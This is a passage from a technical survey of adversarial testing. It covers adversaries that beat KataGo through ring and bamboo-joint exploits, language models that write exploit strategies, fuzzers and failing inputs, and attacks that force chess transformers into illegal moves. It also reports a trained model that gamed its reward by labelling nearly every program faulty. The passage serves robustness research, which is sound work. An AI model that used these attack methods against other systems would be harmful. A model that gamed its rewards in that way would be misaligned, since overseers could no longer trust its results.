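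The team also tested the final target with two adversaries that had not trained against the targets from the intermediate rounds. One, which started from the same early stage as the gift adversary, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Its training took less than 5% as much computation as the target's. It gets the target to build a ring held together by *bamboo joints*, pairs of stones with a gap between them that an opponent normally can't cut. When the adversary threatens to cut one, the target fills the gap, which leaves the ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

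The other started from the finished ring adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. It opens by passing several times. In one game on the project's *Iterated adversarial training* page, it places its first stone on move 9. This opening depends partly on a setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply. Without that setting, KataGo could win immediately by passing when the adversary is Black.

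Both adversaries stopped improving. Judged by their results alone, the final target would have seemed safe at 4,096 visits, but the ninth adversary won most of its games at that setting. When the target used 512 visits, the two adversaries and the gift adversary still won 55% to 91% of their games with only 64 visits, so the difference in lookahead doesn't explain their wins.

### Where a search starts

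A ring adversary trained to beat one repaired target sometimes also beat another it had never trained against. The ninth adversary won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network with 4,096 visits, while the adversary trained for that network won only 5% against the final target of the nine rounds. The kind of ring a search settles on therefore makes a large difference to which programs the adversary can beat.

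The starting point seems to influence which kind of exploit the search finds. The gift exploit came from training that started with an adversary that hadn't yet learned to use rings, and every adversary that started from a finished ring adversary kept using them. However, the adversary that uses bamboo joints had the same early start as the gift adversary and still ended up using rings.

An adversary's starting point may also influence how well its exploit holds up against lookahead. The gift and bamboo-joint adversaries both lost their advantage at high visit counts, while most of those that started from a ring adversary kept much of theirs. The passing opener is an exception. Each adversary came from a single run, and the runs differed in target, curriculum and computation, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting point.

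Weights that play Go well can be a bad starting point for finding exploits. One adversary started from the weights of the KataGo network it was meant to beat, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps. It might have improved later, but other runs had made clear progress by then.

The KataGo developer attributes this pattern to the number of possible ring fights. Rings differ in size, in whether they enclose a safe space of their own, in the condition of the group inside, and in how many liberties the surrounding groups have. Ordinary training games contain too few rings for the network to learn all the combinations. An adversary will probably find one or two of the resulting flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and then gain little from searching for the rest.

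### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Several other Go programs with the ring flaw share this design, which made it a plausible cause. A *vision transformer* can relate distant points in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on games against itself, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans. With 65,536, it won two of three games against professionals.

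The original ring adversary, which had not trained against transformers, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The flaw therefore does not require convolution. The transformer also lost more often to the original adversary as its ordinary play improved during training.

In one test on an 11 × 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a ring position that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. The network has only 16 layers, so a deeper one might evaluate rings better, but the small board should already have made the task easier. The researchers suspect the cause is the training method, in which a program plays only opponents that share its strengths and blind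 spots.

Another attempt to fix the flaw with a new design has so far been tested only on a fixed set of positions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the mixed network on a million games between strong human players. They took 24 positions from Wang and colleagues' games in which a ring was already forming, and had the ring adversary play each 30 times. The adversary won 23.91% of the games against the mixed network and 70.44% against a purely convolutional one trained the same way.

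This is good evidence that the mixed network judges those rings better, but not much evidence of how it would do against an adversary trained to beat it. The pure transformer looked safer on its own fixed test, where it lost 2.5% of games, but those games began from an empty board rather than with a ring half built.

### Measuring robustness by the cost of breaking it

If adversaries keep beating every repaired target, a tester can still ask whether the repairs make them more expensive. Tseng and colleagues define a measure of this, which they call training-compute robustness:

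R_p(π) = the smallest amount of computation that can train an adversary to beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games

Here π is the target, and the adversary may use no more computation per move than the target does. With p = 0.5, the adversary has to win half its games. Dividing R by the compute used to train the target gives a relative measure, which can't exceed 1 in this case because anyone could repeat the target's training and win half the games against it. With white-box access, R is zero in this case because the attacker can copy the weights.

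Nobody can calculate R exactly, because that would mean trying every possible training method, but each successful attack gives an upper limit on R. The table measures the training behind each attack in two ways. One counts only the last stretch of the adversary's training, and the other also counts the training of every earlier adversary it was developed from.

| Target | Adversary's wins | Last stretch of training (GPU-days) | Last stretch, as share of target's cost | Whole history, as share of target's cost |
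| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 1,155 | 4.5% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 1,098 | 3.3% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 293 | 0.7% | 9% |
| Final target of the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 visits | 1,005 | 3.6% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits | 409 | 73% | 467% |

Breaking the May 2024 network took 9% as much compute as training it if the attacker starts from scratch, and 0.7% if the attacker already has the May 2023 adversary. The 26% figure for the nine rounds includes all the earlier attacks, so it would be misleading to treat it as the compute needed for one more.

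The relative measure can also change when the attack doesn't. Wang and colleagues put the original ring adversary's training computation at 14% of KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%, because they estimate that KataGo's training took more computation. More ordinary training therefore makes the target look less robust by this measure, even if attacking it takes as much computation as before. The transformer's figure is 467% because the target took little computation to train and the adversary's total includes the original ring run. Training a second such transformer would have taken 100% of the target's computation, and it would have won about half its games.

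The upper limit can also be far too high, because a better search might do the same with less compute. Progress in an unfinished run doesn't reliably predict later progress. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly. The bamboo-joint adversary improved fairly steadily and then stalled, and Tseng and colleagues say they can't tell whether more training would have led to a similar jump.

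Any figure also depends on how much lookahead the target uses. The bamboo-joint adversary broke the final target at 512 visits using less than 5% of the compute used to train the target, but no fresh adversary has done so at 4,096. Raising the target's visits from 256 to 1,024 took slightly more than four times as much training, mainly because the games took more compute to play. Repeated repairs may therefore have increased the compute needed to attack at high visits without the intermediate targets, but the evidence is only two such runs.

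Tseng and colleagues also use a standard that does not require measuring computation. A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moments, could not consistently turn its losses into wins. None of the programs they tested meets this standard. In the main ring attacks, an amateur could capture the adversary's inner group in time, and against the gift adversary, an amateur would not offer the gift.

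### KataGo's newer networks

No published attack targets a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. A larger, slower type of network first appeared that month, according to KataGo's update log. Tseng and colleagues left it out because attacking it would have required merging a new version of KataGo into their modified copy. A stronger network of this type followed in March 2026, and a still larger one in April 2026, which the project has begun using to generate training games.

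No published adversary appears to have been trained against any of these networks. They may evaluate rings better than their predecessors, since they are larger and have had more training, but games against the old adversaries couldn't show whether they do.

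## Language models as the searcher

The ring adversary started from random weights and had to learn Go by beating one weak version of KataGo after another. A language model starts with knowledge from the textbooks, bug reports and accounts of game strategy in its training text, so it can often write valid inputs and guess where a target will fail before any test has run.

A tester can use a language model for a small part of the search or most of it. EvalPlus, for example, used ChatGPT only to generate some difficult inputs, then mutated them by fixed rules. A model can't reliably evaluate its own proposals, so they need an outside check no matter how much of the search the model does.

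| What the model writes | What it adds | What does the checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few inputs | Valid structure, such as a palindrome where the task requires one | A reference program |
| Changes to an existing input or program | Changes that fit the surrounding text or code | A score, such as coverage or win rate |
| A generator or fuzzer | The format the target accepts | Coverage, crashes or a reference program |
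| A whole opposing strategy, as code | Known tactics and ways of predicting an opponent | The results of games |
| A failing input for one particular program | An argument about where that program goes wrong | A check that the input is valid, and a reference program |

### Writing a best response as code

A trained adversary is a neural network, and the Go team needed an expert to work out from its games what it was doing. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had a language model write the opponent as an ordinary program. They started from an older method that builds up a set of strategies by repeatedly training a network to beat the current ones, and they replaced the training with requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The "oracles" in the title are procedures that return a best response. They don't decide whether an output is wrong.)

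1. Start with a set that contains one simple program.
2. Play every program in the set against every other and record the average results.
3. Compute an equilibrium, a way of mixing the programs so that none of them wins on average against the mixture.
4. Give the model the rules, the interface its program must use, and either the source code of the opponents in the mixture or a summary of how they play. Ask for a program that beats them.
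5. Play the new program against the mixture and, if it loses, send the score back and ask for a revision.
6. Add the program to the set and return to step 2, for 20 rounds in all.

In single-throw rock-paper-scissors, for example, the search could start from a program that always plays rock. The model then writes one that always plays paper. The equilibrium of those two programs is to always play paper, so the model next writes one that always plays scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time, and no program beats that on average.

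A program has more to exploit over many throws because it can look for patterns in its opponent's earlier moves. Hennes and colleagues used matches of 1,000 throws and tried three versions of step 5. One accepted the model's first program, another allowed up to ten revisions, and the last used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, in which a language model changes the programs.

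They tested the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions, which the loop had not used. A player that won every throw would score 1,000. The table also includes a player from the older method, which trains a network by reinforcement learning at each round, a player that learned by playing against itself, and two language models that read the throws so far and predict the opponent's next one.

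| Player | Average score | Worst loss to any of the 43 | Average minus worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, up to ten revisions, shown opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code, first attempt, shown summaries of opponents | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Code, first attempt, told nothing about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Networks trained as best responses | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
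| Learner trained by self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion weights), predicting each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion weights), predicting each throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

Code did far better than the trained best responses, but the learner trained by self-play beat every version of the code on the combined measure. So the result favours code over one particular way of training, and is little evidence about training in general. Code also takes far fewer requests to a language model than having the model predict each throw. With ten revisions allowed, the whole loop makes at most 220 requests and the finished programs make none, while the predicting models take 1,000 requests for each match.

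The row for the model that learned nothing about its opponents shows how well it did with general knowledge alone. Its programs had a good average score but lost 614 points to one opponent. Adding descriptions of the opponents barely changed the average but cut the worst loss by nearly 90%.

The second game was 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck. The test opponents were a nearly perfect strategy that a solver had computed for single hands, a player that always calls, and one that always folds when it can.

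| Player | Average winnings | Worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Code, up to ten revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Code, first attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Networks trained as best responses | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| The nearly perfect strategy | 39.8 | 0.0 |

As with trained adversaries, the worst losses in both tables are only lower bounds on exploitability. The poker figure is especially weak evidence because every version of the code lost most to the nearly perfect strategy, and a perfect strategy often does little to punish mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against a perfect opponent, who throws at random, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every throw.

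The programs are easy to read, which helps testers. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses the estimate to calculate what a raise is worth. It bluffs constantly against the player that always folds and raises only with strong hands against the one that always calls. The AlphaEvolve mixtures won 110.3 on average from the player that always calls, while the nearly perfect strategy, which never adapts, won 62.1.

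To attack one fixed target this way, the tester would replace the mixture with that target and repeat steps 4 and 5. The model then needs a description of how the target plays. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets one from game records. A language model reads the moves from a new program's games, explains why the program lost and suggests changes. The program joins the permanent set only after it wins more than 60% of its games against the programs already there.

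Hennes and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in games with far more to observe, such as StarCraft, where a description of the position and the opponents might not fit into a prompt.

### Raising the weight of hard opponents

When a search scores candidates against several opponents, a candidate can score well by beating the easy ones by larger margins. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, tried to prevent this in a simulated game of capture the flag with three boats on each side. Their system starts from four hand-written strategies. A language model rewrites a whole strategy file of 500 to 1,700 lines, and the system chooses which versions to keep using a weighted score of their results against each opponent.

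Whenever the search finds a new best strategy, the system adds it to the pool of opponents. It also finds the opponent that this strategy beats least often, doubles that opponent's weight and shrinks the others so that the weights still sum to 1. If five opponents each have a weight of 0.2, the hardest opponent's weight rises to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.15. Winning ten percentage points more often against the hardest opponent then adds four points to the score instead of two.

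The system also replays promising strategies over 20 games per opponent, because results from quick three-game tests had almost no correlation with those from longer tests (a rank correlation of 0.11). This is expected, since selecting on three games mostly rewards luck. If a strategy truly wins half its games against an opponent, the standard error of its win rate is about 29 percentage points over three games and about 11 over 20.

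The study then removed one feature at a time. The final measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the win rate with the margin of victory.

| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All three features | 0.521 |
| Without new champions in the pool | 0.450 |
| Without extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 |
| Without the longer games | 0.385 |
| Without any of the three | 0.432 |

Removing the extra weight lowered the score by 0.097, but this is poor evidence that the weighting matters. Li and colleagues ran each reduced version only once, and the test for this change gave p = 0.16, so chance could easily explain the difference. When they ran the complete system three times with the same model, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.108, which is larger than that drop. The version without the weighting also scored about the same as the version with none of the features. The evidence for longer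 games is stronger (p = 0.002), though it also comes from a single run.

The complete system did generalise. With the better of two language models, it won 61.7% of its games against five opponents that were not used in the search. A rival system with a fixed pool won 78% of its games against the opponents it had trained on and 34.2% against the new ones. The comparison allowed each system 400 rounds, but Li and colleagues' system uses more computation per round.

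### What the target's code is worth

A language model can use a program's source code roughly as a gradient attack uses a network's weights. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) measured how much the source code helps against 75 game-playing programs, which language models had written for tournaments in five games, including poker and a version of Snake.

The first task is to recover a target's code from its behaviour. A model watches the target play 20 opponents in each of five rounds and writes a program that should make the same moves. In each round it may also write up to five opponents to draw out informative behaviour. One opponent avoided walls and occupied squares so that it would survive longer and show the target in more situations.

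The score measures how far the model's program has closed the gap between a simple starting program and the target's moves. Under the same conditions, twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with a more capable set of tools and more time to reason. Being able to write opponents improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average gain was tiny, and weaker models often submitted opponents that stood still.

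The second task is to beat the target. Rahmani and colleagues took 20 targets from four of the games and had five models write a counter-strategy, revising it after each of five rounds. The models had either the rules alone, the rules and the recovered code, or the rules and the target's true code. All five models did best with the true code, next best with the recovered code and worst with the rules alone.

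Across targets, the lower a model's win rate without any code, the more it gained from having some. GPT-5 did almost equally well in all three conditions, because it worked out a good strategy anyway after a few rounds of losing and revising. Its advantage from the true code shrank towards zero over the five rounds, while weaker models such as Grok-4.1-fast kept theirs.

Part of that last pattern follows from how the gain is calculated. It is the win rate with code minus the win rate without it, so a model that happens to be unlucky without code looks both weak and quick to benefit. The experiment also used the targets whose code had been recovered best in the first task, which makes the recovered code look more useful. But the models were instructed to write robust strategies, not fragile exploits of the exact code. A tester wants such exploits, so the true code could well be more useful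 in a counterexample search than it was here.

A tester with only black-box access can use recovered code as a substitute for the real code. Like NEUZZ's imitation of a program, the recovered code is a guide only to behaviour the tester has already recorded.

### Reading a program to find a failing input

A language model that can read a program's actual code can try to reason directly to an input that breaks it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests this with REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong solutions submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model sees the problem and a wrong solution, and writes a short program to print an input on which the solution fails. A script checks that the input obeys the problem's limits, and the correct solution's output shows whether the wrong solution fails.

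Sinha and colleagues made REFUTE hard on purpose. They preferred solutions that had passed all the official tests until another contestant found a failing input. They also dropped 58 of 403 candidates because a minute of random testing broke them. A success on REFUTE therefore usually means the model found a failing input that random sampling would have missed.

In February 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about half of the same problems from scratch. Letting it run code before answering didn't help, and giving it the correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%.

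In another experiment, the models had to write a random generator and a slow but simple reference solution, then look for inputs on which the reference and the target disagreed. On average, 35% of all attempts ended with an input that was not a counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's own reference solution was at fault. With a correct reference supplied instead, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, the largest gain among the models. The reference should therefore come from a source other than the model.

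Scores have since risen greatly. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on two successors to REFUTE. UOJ-Bench contains faulty programs from a Chinese contest site, and its hard part includes only programs that had passed the standard tests before someone broke them. USACO-Judge draws on the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad and contains both correct and faulty programs, written by people and language models. The table shows the percentage of faulty programs that each model broke in one attempt.

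| Model | UOJ-Bench, easy | UOJ-Bench, hard | USACO-Judge, easy | USACO-Judge, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 77.0 | 67.1 | 94.5 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5.2, no tools | 65.3 | 57.3 | 91.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, no tools | 16.7 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, able to run code | 41.3 | 31.5 | 79.4 | 45.9 |
| The same model after training for this task | 61.5 | 50.7 | 96.6 | 79.4 |

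Across both benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of the faulty programs and the best model tested broke 81.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with REFUTE's 9%, because the programs differ and the newer benchmarks also count crashes and timeouts. But the hard part of UOJ-Bench resembles the part of REFUTE whose programs had passed all the official tests, where the two best models of early 2025 succeeded about 4% of the time. A different choice of programs is unlikely to explain the rise from 4% there to 67% on UOJ-Bench's hard part. Stronger models have come out since Claude Opus 4.8, so current scores are probably higher.

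The last row of the table comes from a model that Deng and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. They first rewarded it for correctly judging whether a program was faulty. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it learned to call nearly all of them faulty and almost stopped running tests. They then gave most of the reward only for an input that broke the program. The share of faulty programs that it broke rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

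Three competitive programmers also examined 400 of the trained model's verdicts and explanations. For programs that compile, the model's input broke the program in 71.6% of the cases where the explanation was right and in 10.3% of those where it was wrong or empty. A failing input therefore usually comes with a correct explanation of the fault, but the tester still has to check the explanation separately.

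In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a language model first tries to make the checking tools accept an invalid input or reject a valid one, and repairs any flaws it finds. It then reads the target program, runs it on small inputs to test for suspected bugs, and writes a generator that produces a large failing input. An input counts as a counterexample only if it is valid, the reference solution handles it and the target fails on it.

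Their treatment of hashing shows how reading the code can help. Suppose a program decides whether two strings are equal by comparing their *hashes*, numbers between 0 and about a billion computed from the characters. Two different strings have the same hash about once in a billion pairs, so testing random pairs would almost never expose the fault. A tester who has seen the hash function can hash about 37,000 random strings, which form nearly 700 million pairs, with an even chance of finding a match. The model only has to recognise the hash and choose this method.

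This kind of reading now finds faults in important software. In October 2026, the PHP project, whose language runs most websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with AI models, according to The Next Web.

### Writing the fuzzer

A language model that reads a program closely produces one input at a time. To get millions of inputs, the tester can ask the model to write a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs. This is most useful for targets that reject nearly all random input, such as a database that accepts only valid SQL. Writing the rules for generating valid input by hand takes a lot of work. For example, one well-known generator of test programs for C compilers is 80,000 lines long.

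Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025), in *ELFuzz*, had a small language model, CodeLlama with 13 billion weights, write such generators in stages.

1. Start with a generator that prints random text.
2. Have the model make 200 altered versions by joining two generators, finishing one that breaks off at a random point, or rewriting a few missing lines.
3. Run each version, feed 1,000 of its outputs to the target and record the code they reach.
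4. Discard versions that fail or add nothing, and keep the ten that reach the most code between them.
5. Repeat from step 2 for 50 rounds.

Step 4 compares which code the generators reach, not just how much. Suppose one reaches 60 branches, another reaches 50 of the same ones, and a third reaches only 20, all of them new. Ranking by branch count would keep the first two, which together cover 60 branches, while Chen and colleagues' rule keeps the first and third, which cover 80. When they replaced this rule with an ordinary ranking, coverage fell by 6.6% to 62.5%, depending on the target. None of the three ways of altering generators mattered as much.

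The experimenters tried the method on seven programs and passed the generated inputs to a standard coverage-guided fuzzer, which ran for 24 hours. On cvc5, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, the generated inputs covered 434.8% more code than those of the next best method. On SQLite, a widely used database, the fuzzer triggered up to 216.7% more of the faults the experimenters had planted. For simple formats such as JSON, the other methods caught up within the day because random mutation soon produces valid input.

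These comparisons leave out the time needed to build the generators, which was between 20 and 56 hours for the programs with published figures. On SQLite, the fuzzer took 30 minutes to trigger three quarters of the faults it would eventually find, while a fuzzer with a hand-written grammar took 18 hours to trigger as many. But the model had first spent about 41 hours building the generator, so a tester who already had a grammar would have triggered that many faults sooner by using it, at least the first time.

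In a 14-day run on cvc5, the method found five new bugs, and the developers had already fixed two of them before Chen and colleagues could report them. No other fuzzer ran alongside it, so the result does not show whether other fuzzers would have missed these bugs.

### What the model may overlook

A model's knowledge of what tends to go wrong may also steer it away from anything new. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who state that their method depends on the model having seen the target's input format in training, and who expect trouble with private software and non-text formats. Their method missed some planted faults that other methods triggered, and six of these required features that its generators never used, such as Python's match statement, added only in 2021. That fits a preference for familiar features, but six cases could also be due to chance, and on SQLite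 the generators did reach some rarely used commands.

The same preference might keep a model from finding a new kind of failure, but this is conjecture. Before 2022, little or nothing in print described the ring trick in Go. A language model asked at that time how to beat KataGo would probably have suggested older weaknesses of Go programs. The trained adversary was not biased toward those weaknesses, and it found the ring trick because the trick won games.

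A searcher may also share blind spots with its target, particularly when the target is a language model or a program written by one. If both wrongly learned from the same text that a Python set keeps its elements in order, the target would make that mistake and the searcher would not think to test for it. This is also conjecture. The nearest evidence is that the faulty reference solutions in REFUTE spoiled about as many searches for the best model (32% of all samples) as for the worst (28%), but similar rates don't show that the models failed on the same problems. A direct test would compare how often a model breaks its own programs with how often it breaks programs written by others. USACO-Judge would allow this, since it includes programs by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but its headline scores don't separate programs by author.

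If shared blind spots exist, they do less damage when the model only proposes inputs. The model may miss a counterexample, but mutation or random sampling may still find it. If the model also supplies the oracle, it can accept a wrong output even when the search finds the input that triggers it.

Models might also repeat failing inputs they saw in training. None of the studies here measures how often this happens, though several take precautions. Sinha and colleagues chose Codeforces partly because the site hides most failing inputs. Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge from contests held in 2026, but the official USACO test data are public, so a model trained late enough could have seen them. Hennes and colleagues accept that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for rock-paper-scissors, but argue that the model still had to find a strategy against a new mixture of opponents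 each time.

Memorisation matters to a tester who uses a model's success on old programs to estimate how well it would search a new one, but not to a tester who only wants to show that a target fails, because a memorised counterexample is still valid.

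## Different searches run against the same target

The results so far don't show whether the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo is a stronger searcher than the language models that broke faulty programs. The targets were unrelated, the search budgets were very different, and the oracle was the rules of Go for the adversary but a reference program for the language models. Ranking searches requires running them against the same target with the same oracle. A few studies have done this, including Fluri and colleagues' comparison of a genetic algorithm with random sampling on Leela.

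### Forcing a chess model into an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ran five attacks against 24 small transformers. Each transformer learned chess only from lists of moves, written as pairs of squares such as e2e4. It continues a list by predicting the next move, which may be illegal. Balogh and Jelasity call a model *sound* if it continues every legal, unfinished game with a legal move. A single counterexample disproves soundness, and the rules of chess determine exactly whether a predicted move is legal.

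Each test begins with the first ten moves of a game from the model's own training data. The attacker then plays White and the model plays Black. White makes only legal moves, and the attack succeeds if Black ever makes an illegal move or announces the end of a game that isn't over. Balogh and Jelasity played 1,000 such games per model for each of five ways to choose White's moves:

- Random: any legal move. This needs only the rules.
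- Likeliest: the legal move that the model considers most probable. This is barely an attack, because the model in effect plays both sides and the attacker only corrects White's illegal moves.
- Least likely: the legal move that the model considers least probable, which should lead to unfamiliar positions.
- Wrong board: the legal move after which a *probe* makes the largest error. A probe is a small classifier that reads the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, so this attack needs more access than any of the others.
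- Illegal reply: the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal answer. White has to try every legal move on the model first, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

Suppose White has two legal moves. The model's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 2% after the first move and 30% after the second, so the illegal-reply attack plays the second. Black may still reply legally, for example if a legal move has a probability of 40%, and White then repeats the calculation on the next turn.

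The table shows how often each attack succeeded against models that were trained with standard next-token prediction and always played their most probable move. Three of the models were trained on games of random legal moves and one on 16 million human games from Lichess.

| Attack | 500,000 random games | 2 million random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
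| Random | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Likeliest | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| Least likely | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Wrong board | 88.6% | 77.9% | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Illegal reply | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% | about 39% |

Success against the model trained on 10 million random games depended heavily on the choice of attack. In 10,000 held-out games, 99.86% of the model's moves were legal. The likeliest-move attack broke it in 17% of games, which a tester might attribute to occasional errors, while an attack that looked one move ahead broke it in 97%.

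The Lichess model seemed much safer when games began with openings from its training data. Two of the attacks failed in more than nine games out of ten, and the strongest succeeded in fewer than four out of ten. When Balogh and Jelasity started from random legal openings, the illegal-reply attack succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The success rate of random play also rose, from 11% to 50% after the longest openings, so changing the starting position helped the tester about as much as changing the attack. The wrong-board attack succeeded in only 25% of games after the longest openings.

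Their explanation is that a model trained on human games learns to predict good moves as well as legal ones, and good moves keep the game in familiar positions. This effect seems to require a large dataset, because random play succeeded 82% of the time against a model trained on only 500,000 high-quality games. The model trained on 8 million games played by the engine Stockfish lost only 15% of its games to random play, but 64% to a variant of the illegal-reply attack that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies.

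### What the success rate leaves out

Balogh and Jelasity also changed what the models learned to predict. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the move that was played next, while their alternative teaches it to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. For the Lichess data, this raised the share of legal moves in test games from 99.85% to 99.98%, but random play broke the model in 91% of games, up from 11%.

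The two results are compatible because the games had very different lengths. Against random play, the ordinary model's games lasted about 50 moves on average, probably because it plays well enough to win quickly. The retrained model's training did not favor good moves, and its games lasted about 132. No training game ran past 150 moves, and beyond that point many of the models suddenly became very unreliable. The success rate therefore partly measures whether a game passes 150 moves. For games of ordinary length, the retraining seems to teach the rules better, and Balogh and Jelasity interpret the result the same way.

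A third change, training some models to predict the board position along with moves, had almost no effect. The predicted positions were nearly perfect for models trained on the larger datasets, but the illegal-reply attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time against the model trained on 10 million random games.

This also helps explain why the wrong-board attack did so badly despite having the most access. It confuses the probe, but the model's choice of move hardly depends on what the probe reads. When the attack made one of the models trained on large datasets play an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board in only 2% to 19% of cases. In the rest, the correct information about the board was available inside the network, and the model made an illegal move anyway. Access to a network's internal activity helps a search only if the activity it reads affects the output.

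The ranking of attacks can also depend on what the oracle counts as a violation. The likeliest-move attack succeeded 29% of the time against the Lichess model, but 21 of those percentage points came from the model announcing the end of an unfinished game and only 3 from illegal moves. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, mostly because a player resigns or the players agree to a draw, so the model may have learned to resign. Balogh and Jelasity count these announcements as violations, which is fair under their definition. A tester who counted only illegal moves would rank random play, at 5%, above the likeliest-move attack.

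The searches also differ in how much computation they need. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, which chose from its four most probable tokens at each step, an illegal-reply game took about 29 seconds on one GPU and succeeded 96% of the time. A random game took 0.9 seconds and succeeded 70% of the time. Random play therefore produced a failure about every 1.3 seconds, while the illegal-reply attack, the strongest, produced one about every 30 seconds. Random play is the faster way to test only whether the model is sound. The stronger attack is worth the extra computation when random play rarely succeeds, or when the tester wants to know whether the model can be broken from nearly any position.

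### Counting tests or counting hours

A similar reversal occurs with fuzzers for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, keeping a two-legged robot on its feet, and driving through simulated traffic. They counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same starting conditions. Most of these inputs are continuous, so the results may not carry over to moves or tokens, but the same budget problem applies.

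On the hill, the best fuzzer, MDPFuzz, made the car fail in 1.31% of its tests, a rate 44% higher than random testing's 0.91%. But random testing needs no calculation between tests, so in the same time it ran about 627,000 tests, compared with 446,000 for MDPFuzz. As a result, MDPFuzz found only 2% more distinct crashes, 5,861 compared with 5,731.

Random testing also came second with the walking robot, finding 8,026 crashes to MDPFuzz's 11,945. SeqDivFuzz, which spends much of its time checking whether a test resembles earlier ones, ran only 7,413 tests and found 97 crashes. Time spent choosing tests matters less in the traffic simulator, where a single test takes about 20 seconds. Random testing came fourth there, with 157 crashes to MDPFuzz's 291, although MDPFuzz's count varied by more than half between runs.

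The number of crashes also doesn't show how many kinds of crash a method found. Kang and colleagues grouped the traffic crashes by how the car behaved. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into 2 groups, while random testing's 157 fell into about 6. The methods also found crashes from almost entirely different starting conditions. That is a reason to run more than one method, though two starting conditions can expose the same flaw.

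An unfair baseline can produce a misleading ranking. MDPFuzz originally measured coverage, meaning how much a new run differed from earlier ones, and its designers reported that this helped it find more faults. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rebuilt it and compared it with random testing and a version without coverage, running 5,000 tests per method on each of seven targets. The version without coverage found at least as many faults as the full version on every target, including 33% more in a traffic simulator. They suspect that the simpler version in the original comparison still calculated coverage without using it, which would have slowed it down.

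Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven targets, including a taxi moving on a grid, which is a discrete domain. The exception was a lunar lander with the lowest failure rate, about 0.5% of inputs, where guidance would ideally help most. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested 4 million evenly spaced inputs and found that the failures clustered, a pattern the fuzzers could have exploited but didn't.

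### Searching with reinforcement learning for a single bad input

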